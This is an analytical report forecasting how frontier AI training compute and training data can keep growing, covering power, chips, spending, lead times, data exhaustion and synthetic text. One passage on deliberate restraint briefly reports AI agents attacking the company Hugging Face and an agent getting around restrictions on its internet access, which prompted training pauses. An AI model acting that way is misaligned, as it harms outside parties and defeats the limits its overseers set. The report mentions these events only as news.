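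It is unclear whether compute has returned to its old trend line, because OpenAI has given no FLOP total for Astra. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is plausible for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a 90-day run would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached 3 × 10²⁷ by then. The gap may not be real, since Astra could have trained for longer or with faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the Grok 4 estimate is itself very uncertain. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the chips the company might have used. You's forecast for 2027 therefore can't be checked yet.

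The cause is still partly uncertain. Diminishing returns from cheap post-training and the arrival of new data centres would both lead to a larger training run in 2026, so such a run would not show which was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### Large jumps in the history of technology

Four breaks in one field are too few to show what usually causes breaks. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a broader survey by the research group AI Impacts of 38 trends, from ship sizes to superconductors. Ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The ten largest fall roughly into four groups by likely cause, although Grace is unsure about several of them.

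| Likely cause | Events |
|---|---|
| A fast-improving technology reached the minimum range it needed | First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), first intercontinental missile (1957) |
| A new method replaced ships for carrying messages | Transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866) |
| New physics or a new class of material | Nuclear weapons (1945), the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) |
| Somebody wanted an unusually big or far-reaching object | Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun, George Washington Bridge |

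The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could first fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the record rose about fourfold in a single flight.

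The survey found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of its trends, or about 12 of the 38. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so this isn't a base rate for technology in general. It collected around ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They followed no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions. If a trend with a large jump was five times as likely to enter the survey as one without, correcting for this would reduce the odds from 12 to 26 to 2.4 to 26, and the true share would be about 8%. The factor of five is invented, but it illustrates why Grace treats 32% as at most an upper bound.

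Even a correct base rate for jumps would apply poorly to training compute. Training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a "large" jump, equal to a century of progress, would require an impossible 10⁷⁰-fold increase. Sharp changes in the growth rate are more relevant. Grace counted them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

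Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. Training compute is arguably such a feature, because a company can raise it by spending more, without inventing anything. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years and held some size records for around forty years. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was a milder jump of the same kind. The two AI performance trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, and even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

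### Which causes could be seen beforehand

A forecaster could have anticipated some of these breaks by watching a second trend. In the 1950s, rockets were improving faster than planes, and a ballistic missile can't cross the Atlantic without flying at thousands of miles an hour. Grace concludes that someone following both trends could have predicted the jump in speed. Similarly, language models were visibly approaching the overall frontier before 2020. The end of the period when post-training used little compute could be calculated in advance, and Epoch AI published a forecast of it about a year before Astra.

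In principle, anyone who compared the largest training runs with the largest clusters could have seen the 2018 slowdown, but the warnings that Sevilla and colleagues cite came later. Neil Thompson's group argued in 2020 that compute needs were growing faster than hardware could keep up, and Lohn and Musser warned in 2022 that growth at OpenAI's old rate was unsustainable and might already be slowing.

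Discoveries are much harder to foresee. The compute record gave no sign before 2010 that larger networks would justify the extra compute, or before September 2024 that reasoning training would work so well. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a follow-up from AI Impacts, suggests that a major advance usually comes after a stretch of unusually fast progress, but its author had not checked the pattern rigorously and drew many examples from the same skewed survey. One commenter objected that the measured masses of uranium and its fission products would have revealed more about nuclear weapons than any trend in explosives. The objection applies to AI too, since small experiments with a new training method are likely to give earlier warning than a chart of past runs.

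Company decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to release a smaller GPT-5, also tend to become clear only afterwards, but construction is easier to follow. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for the next model. With similar chips and a training run of similar length, that model would use four times Astra's compute. To keep up with growth of 5× a year, OpenAI would have to release it by about July 2027.

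## Whether compute can keep growing

To train a larger model, companies have to pay for the chips, find electricity to run them and wait for data centers to be built, so a projection of training compute depends on assumptions about budgets, power and construction.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

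| Source of growth | Growth a year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly. The two figures differ because many models lack data for at least one of the three rates. Among models with all three, the combined growth was 4.3× a year. Utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

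Based on this split, if training runs stopped getting longer, compute would still grow 2.4× a year through more and faster chips. Faster chips alone would make it grow 1.4× a year.

Compute is also spending multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts growth in the cost of training frontier models at 2.5× a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.3×. Multiplied together, these give 3.3×, below the report's 4–5× for compute. Rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on these figures, as it does on the newer rates from Epoch AI's dashboard.

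### How long a run can last

For a model due on a fixed date, starting earlier gives more training time but means using older chips and algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor *h*, the effective compute of a run lasting L years is proportional to

L ÷ (a × h)ᴸ

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(a × h). Epoch AI uses a = 3 for algorithms and h = 1.35 for chips, which gives L = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress could be between 2× and 6× a year. The training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

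A company gives up relatively little effective compute by training for less than the optimal time. In the same formula, a run half as long as the optimum achieves 82% of the maximum, and a two-month run achieves half. A shorter run also frees the cluster sooner. Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months, and this trade-off may be why. Going from two months to 8.6 would multiply compute by 4.3, equal to about eleven months of growth at 5× a year, but a company could only do it once.

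### How Epoch AI reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. It considered four constraints, and estimated the power constraint separately for training at one site and at several.

| Constraint | What would be available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
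| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | Batches of 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, these constraints allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Extending the trend at the time, 4× a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives the same figure after six years. Epoch AI did not try to determine whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

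The power estimate started from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States:

1. At 15% growth a year, capacity reaches about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI grow 8% a year, from 37 to 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The best-supplied company gets a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 GW.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a run 5,000 times smaller. Llama trained on 16,000 H100s, which drew about 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, they would need about 17 GW, twice the projected supply.

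Time is a bigger obstacle to getting that power than money. Epoch AI estimated that supplying electricity would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

The main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Silicon was less scarce, as the two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Packaging capacity had been growing 30% to 100% a year, so Epoch AI used that range for growth in chip production. Forecasts for memory were similar, and one analyst firm expected output to grow 45% a year. Memory makers had raised output faster in 2024, but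 largely by converting production of ordinary memory, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

Delays between chips limit the size of a training run because much of the work has to happen in sequence. Each batch of text changes the parameters that the next batch uses, and within a batch the layers run one after another, with chips exchanging results. Epoch AI estimated that one matrix multiplication and exchange within a server takes 13.7 microseconds. Each layer needs eight of these operations, four forward and four backward, so it takes at least 110 microseconds per batch. That would cap a nine-month run at about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and slower links between servers could lower the cap to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

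Spreading a training run across the country adds little delay. Synchronising data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre takes 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The volume of data is a bigger problem, because sending each update for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single network switch would take about five seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can use many switches in parallel, so Epoch AI didn't expect data volume to limit runs before power does.

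### What *AI in 2030* changed

Epoch AI later estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the estimate in the 2024 study. That difference matters little, since it equals about five months of growth at 5× a year. The more important change is that Epoch AI now expected growth to come from more chips and probably not from longer runs. This raises the power needed to about 10 GW, even though the run is smaller.

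To find how fast a training run's power demand grows, divide the growth in compute by the growth in energy efficiency multiplied by the growth in run length. With compute growing 4.5× a year, efficiency 1.4× and run length 1.4×, power grows 2.3× a year. If run length grows only 1.15×, power has to grow 2.8×. In a white paper with EPRI, an electric power research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, but it did not model in detail whether suppliers could provide that much. It also considered it plausible that total AI capacity in the United States would exceed 50 GW by then, compared with the 30 GW in its 2024 calculation.

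Both estimates for 2030 imply slower growth than the current trend. Training compute would have to grow 3.0× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, or 2.6× a year to reach 10²⁹. At the current 5× a year, it would pass 2 × 10²⁹ in spring 2029. Grok 4's compute is uncertain, and the 2024 figure was meant as a conservative estimate of what is feasible. Still, that study's central estimate doesn't support extending the 5× trend to 2030.

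### One run's share of the world's chips

Training runs are far from using all the available compute. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training run would take 0.35% of that.

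A run that occupies 2.1% of the world's chips for two months uses 0.35% of a year's compute. The 2.1% share is consistent with *AI in 2030*, which estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while operating.

If training runs grow 5× a year and capacity grows 2.5×, their share of capacity doubles every year and reaches 100% in about eight years. An older Epoch AI estimate has total capacity growing 3.3× a year since 2022, and at that rate reaching 100% would take nearly fourteen years. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from the total, so the stock of working chips is somewhat smaller.

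A single company would reach its limit much sooner. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about 12% of the world total. If a company with that share put 80% of its chips into a single 90-day run, it would use 2.3% of the world's annual compute. If the share used by a run starts at 0.35% and doubles each year, it would reach 2.3% in under three years, around 2028. After that, the company's runs could grow only as fast as its stock of chips, unless it trained for longer or gained a larger share of the world's supply.

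The limits on a single site are tighter still. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million in July, and its *AI chips* page named Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November.

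At 30% utilisation, the largest site's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That would have been just enough for July 2026, when growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, only about a third of what the trend would require by then. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could close much of the gap, as could training across several sites, which Google already does.

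### Chips and spending in late 2026

Chip supply was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments and more than an eighth of the world's stock in January. Unit shipments rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

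Spending rose along with compute. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, with $21.7 billion expected in the next. The doubling Broadcom predicts for 2027 would be slower growth. Broadcom may also be taking business from other suppliers, so its sales are a poor guide to the total, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 2.5× a year.

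Companies have also made longer-term commitments. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion was for a 1 GW project for Anthropic. If the rest cost as much per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost $700 billion. All the chips Epoch AI was tracking at the start of 2026 would draw a little over 10 GW, excluding servers and cooling. If these sites open on time, power for AI will have grown much faster than in the central case of the 2024 study, but most of them have yet to be built.

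### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, argues that money will run short first. It compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold between them, or 3.55× a year, while the cost of a cluster rises about 2.35× a year. Abilene would cost $22–28 billion. At that rate, its successor in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and a cluster in 2030 about $770 billion. Nesov considers the 2028 cluster borderline plausible and the 2030 cluster out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

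Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4× a year. Clusters would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until around 2050.

Nesov's figures match those in *AI in 2030* for the end of the decade. He expects runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, and two years of growth at 1.4× a year would bring them to 10²⁹. The two forecasts differ on how compute grows before and after 2030.

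Commenters on the essay accepted that growth would slow but disputed by how much. One calculated growth from chip production instead of budgets. With production growing 1.3× a year and chips improving 1.2×, compute would still grow 1.56× a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Others pointed out that chip makers could cut their large profit margins. Nesov replied that even eliminating them would save less than three years.

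So far, events fit his schedule. In Epoch AI's list of data centres, Abilene reaches a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, close to the 1.1 million he assumed. His condition about commercial success looks less secure. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue would need to keep growing for years to pay for a $770 billion cluster. But Lohn and Musser's 2022 warning of a slowdown came too early, and a forecast that spending must stop at $140 billion could easily do the same.

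### Lead times

Even with plenty of money, larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates the delay between planning an AI project and using the result at different levels of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
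| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay, although a later passage in the same article implies eight months. The delay slows growth rather than just postponing it, because investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times as much money at once. They invest in steps and wait to see the returns from one before paying for the next.

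OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2× a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase takes one year longer than that, growth falls to 1.8× a year, and if the one after it takes two years longer, growth falls to 1.6×. Under these simple assumptions, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2033, instead of 2030 on the old trend. Epoch AI's own calculation gives 2035, so the exact delay depends on how the added years accumulate.

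The argument applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow 5× a year for another year or two if companies devoted more of their chips to them.

Epoch AI also lists several ways the argument could fail. Better benchmarks might let investors judge the returns before a product is released. Companies might apply for permits before they have funding, or pay more to build faster. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Automation could also shorten construction. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown because it doubts these measures would save enough time.

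Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Broadcom's financing plan runs to the end of 2028, so some investors are committing money well before they can see the returns. But the list of planned data centres suggests slower growth. The largest site would grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, which is 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since 2024. Developers could still announce larger sites, but construction typically takes about two years, so few of those would open by January 2028.

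### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also choose to train less than their chips allow. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

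Short pauses barely affect a trend. If training compute grows 5× a year, a two-week delay leaves it 6% below the trend line, and a three-month delay leaves it a third below. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the line shifts down slightly but keeps its slope. Compute may also return to the original line, because suppliers keep delivering chips during a pause and the next run can use them.

Repeated pauses would lower the growth rate. If companies lost three months of growth every year, compute would grow 3.3× a year instead of 5×. The effects of restraint would also last longer if companies cancelled data centres, since replacing that capacity would take years. None of the physical estimates for 2030 account for restraint, and past growth in compute gives little indication of how likely it is.

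## Whether training data will run out

An exhaustion date marks when a single training run would use all the usable text that people have published. To project one, a forecaster extends the growth of datasets until it crosses the estimated stock of text:

years left = log(S ÷ D) ÷ (log g − log h)

S is the stock, D is the largest dataset so far, and g and h are the yearly growth factors of datasets and of the stock.

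Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, on 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language datasets grow 2.7× a year. If the stock of training text is 300 trillion tokens and doesn't grow, a dataset growing at that rate from Llama 4 Scout's size would use all of it in two years, by spring 2027. A stock of 100 trillion would have lasted until early 2026, and 1,000 trillion would last until mid-2028. A tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.3 years because datasets grow so quickly.

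### The 2022 estimate and its revision

The best-known estimates come from Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?* They separated high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, from everything else online. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, public code and scientific papers, then assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, which gave a high-quality stock of about 9 trillion words, growing 4–5% a year. The largest dataset at the time had 2 trillion words. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Epoch gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for exhausting the high-quality stock, depending on how it projected demand. Low-quality text would last until the 2030s or 2040s.

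Demand for training data grew about as fast as forecast. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate of the total stock of high-quality text. But developers had not run out of data, because the estimate left out a lot of text they could use.

In a revision of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimated stock of text from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. New experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated sources, which increased the estimate fivefold. Other experiments had shown that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss of performance, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

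The median date for training data running out moved to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If dataset size grows 2.7× a year, a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.4 years longer, so the new estimate of the stock accounts for most of the shift.

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes training on the same text more than once. A rough calculation with other Epoch AI figures gives the same total. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, and FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, leaves out about 85% of the text collected for it. Keeping 15% of the indexed web leaves 75 trillion tokens, and training on those four times makes 300 trillion.

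### The Chinchilla rule

Forecasters can also derive demand from compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best predictions by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. Substituting N = D ÷ 20 into C = 6 × N × D gives

C = 6 × D² ÷ 20, or D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

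For Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, D is about 41 trillion tokens, for a model with 2 trillion parameters. If half of that compute went to reinforcement learning, pre-training would need only 29 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 54 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, it would reach that level around the start of 2028.

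The result changes with the size of the stock and with the number of tokens per parameter:

| Assumption | Usable tokens | Tokens per parameter | Largest run (FLOP) | Reached at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 300 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | Start of 2028 |
| A single pass over 75 trillion | 75 trillion | 20 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | Spring 2026 |
| Four passes over 300 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 20 | 4.3 × 10²⁹ | Autumn 2029 |
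| Overtrained by 5× | 300 trillion | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | Start of 2027 |
| Sparse model, 1 in 8 parameters active | 300 trillion | 60 | 9 × 10²⁷ | Spring 2027 |
| Sparse model, 1 in 32 parameters active | 300 trillion | 120 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | Late 2026 |

Doubling the stock of text delays the date when training data runs out by ten months, while doubling the tokens per parameter brings it forward by five. The autumn 2029 date holds only if the stock contains 300 trillion tokens of unique text. The 2024 estimate already allows for repetition, so assuming four passes over that amount counts repetition twice.

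Developers "overtrain" a model when they use more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. The resulting model is smaller and cheaper to run, but performs somewhat worse than one that follows the rule with the same training compute. Villalobos and colleagues consider overtraining by 5× reasonable for frontier models. Developers overtrain smaller models much more. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, was trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter, 80 times what the rule recommends.

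The figures for sparse models come from *Slowdown After 2028*, which cites experiments showing that such models need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense ones. The essay also notes that Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for its largest Llama 3 model. Doubling the ratio in the last row to 240 would move the date to mid-2026.

All these dates depend on compute continuing to grow 5× a year. If limits on power, chips or money slow that growth to 3×, the base-case date moves to early 2029.

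After that date, developers could still train larger models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before performance levelled off.

### What repeated text is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) compared models trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of unique text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Forecasters who treat four passes over the same text as nearly equal to four times as much fresh text usually rely on this work.

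Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, then looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same error in one pass. If U unique tokens, read several times for a total of D, do as well as E fresh tokens, then

average value of a repeated token = (E − U) ÷ (D − U)

In the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. If frontier models behaved the same way, five passes over 75 trillion tokens would be worth 75 + 0.5 × 300 = 225 trillion fresh tokens. That would be enough for a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little over half the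 base case.

Too much repetition can make a model worse, which a simple multiplier on the stock can't represent. In the cases Chai and Xiong could compare, about a quarter of the models that repeated their text ended with a higher error than a single pass over the same text would have given. With a fixed set of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the unique text grew along with the model. Frontier developers facing a fixed stock would also be training on a fixed set of text, but with models perhaps a thousand times larger than any in the experiment.

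A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* gave another reason to doubt that these results extrapolate, arguing that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already explains the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it may add less than repeating a small one. Nesov, who wrote the essay, replied that scaling laws already account for this overlap because they measure what more unique text adds. That explains why new text has diminishing returns, but not how much a second pass over such a large dataset would help.

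### Filtering and other sources of text

Filtering leaves less text but can improve the model. In the comments on his essay, Nesov points to an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model trained twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia did better than one trained once on the whole dataset. The usable stock of text therefore depends on how selective a developer is.

Publishers can also withdraw text. In *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, Jones (2024) reports a sharp rise in the number of data providers that block AI companies' web crawlers. If developers lost a quarter of the stock, data would run out about four months earlier in the base case.

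Private text could add more training data than is lost when websites block crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, that messaging apps hold about as many, and that using both would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen, because it would violate users' privacy and the text belongs to competing companies. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

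### Images and video

Epoch AI estimates that the internet has around ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, enough to delay exhaustion by about a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* allows for a tenfold or greater increase in the stock, which would add nearly three years.

These totals depend heavily on how a model encodes images. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same ten trillion images would count as ten quadrillion tokens without containing any more information. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video.

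### Synthetic text

Developers can use models to rewrite existing text or write new text, and the evidence for rewriting is stronger so far. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 training runs. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Models trained on mixtures with newly generated textbooks showed signs of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models lose the rarer and more varied parts of human writing.

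Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested rewriting as a way to train on scarce text. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. A second model rephrased the text or turned it into questions and answers. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they retrained the second one to target what the main model had not yet learned. This produced 3.4 to 5.2 times as many "effective tokens" as plain repetition, where effective tokens are the amount of unique text that would give the same result in a single pass.

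A gain that large would delay the exhaustion of training data at the frontier by one and a half to two years, but frontier developers might not get the same gain. The rewriting model was trained on far more text than the model it produced data for. Yu and Xiong rewarded it for staying faithful to the source, which should limit how much outside knowledge it passed on. But a frontier developer has no model trained on much more than the web.

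DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested synthetic text in longer training runs, including one that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Its method beat a leading synthetic dataset by an average of 2.6 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, but it also concludes there is "no silver bullet". Data Stewards, a website about data policy, concludes more cautiously from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training but hasn't produced better models than high-quality real text. In Yu and Xiong's two larger models, rewritten text did beat the same amount of unique web text, so the disagreement may partly be about which real text to use for comparison.

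Generating text also takes compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of its current best, using only text that the current model generates. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters as the current one. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, but Epoch AI assumes that the current model must reason step by step to produce good enough text, which takes ten times as much compute. That comes to 2 × 10 ÷ 3.2 = 6.3 FLOP per token for each parameter of the new model, about the same as the 6 needed to train on it. Synthetic text would therefore roughly double the compute needed, equal to five months of growth at 5× a year. Epoch AI called this very speculative in 2024 because nobody had shown that synthetic text works in pre-training at the frontier.

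### Reinforcement learning environments

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and generated trillions of tokens attempting the problems. That is perhaps one human-written token for every hundred thousand the model generated.

The scarce input is then environments, which combine a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the result. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that AI companies are focusing on expanding compute for reinforcement learning. An article in IEEE Spectrum argues that building good environments has replaced finding data as the bottleneck in AI.

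Some subjects are much easier to turn into environments than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that testing a scientific claim often requires a real experiment, and that published papers leave out most of the work behind a result.

It is also uncertain how much these environments teach. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a 2025 experiment in which models did better on their first few attempts after reinforcement learning. But the original models solved more problems when allowed more attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark). This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The training runs lasted only 150 to 450 steps, so they are weak evidence about the much longer runs that followed.

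### What to measure instead of tokens

The total number of training tokens is no longer a good measure to extrapolate, because it gives equal weight to new text, text repeated for the tenth time, paraphrases, parts of images and failed attempts at maths problems. A company could raise its total tenfold in a year without finding any new text. The number of unique human-written tokens is still meaningful to track over time, but only for pre-training.

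Yu and Xiong's effective tokens would measure how much fresh text a given amount of repeated or rewritten text is worth. Yu and Xiong also define an available-data ratio, which divides the unique text a developer has by the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends for the developer's compute. The lower the ratio, the more the developer would have to rely on repeated or rewritten text. With 75 trillion unique tokens, the ratio is 1.8 for a run of Grok 4's size. It falls to 0.09 for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, which is close to the 0.1 in most of Yu and Xiong's experiments.

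A developer that has run out of fresh text can't measure effective tokens at full size, because the method requires comparison runs on fresh text. It would have to measure the value of a substitute, such as repeated text, on small models and extrapolate, even though the value of repetition changes with model size and the amount of unique text.

For reinforcement learning, a better record would give the number of distinct tasks by subject and difficulty, and how reliably the environment scores them. Companies publish little of this information.

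Better rewriting of training data also improves algorithmic efficiency, so a forecaster who counts the gain as extra data should not count it again as algorithmic progress.

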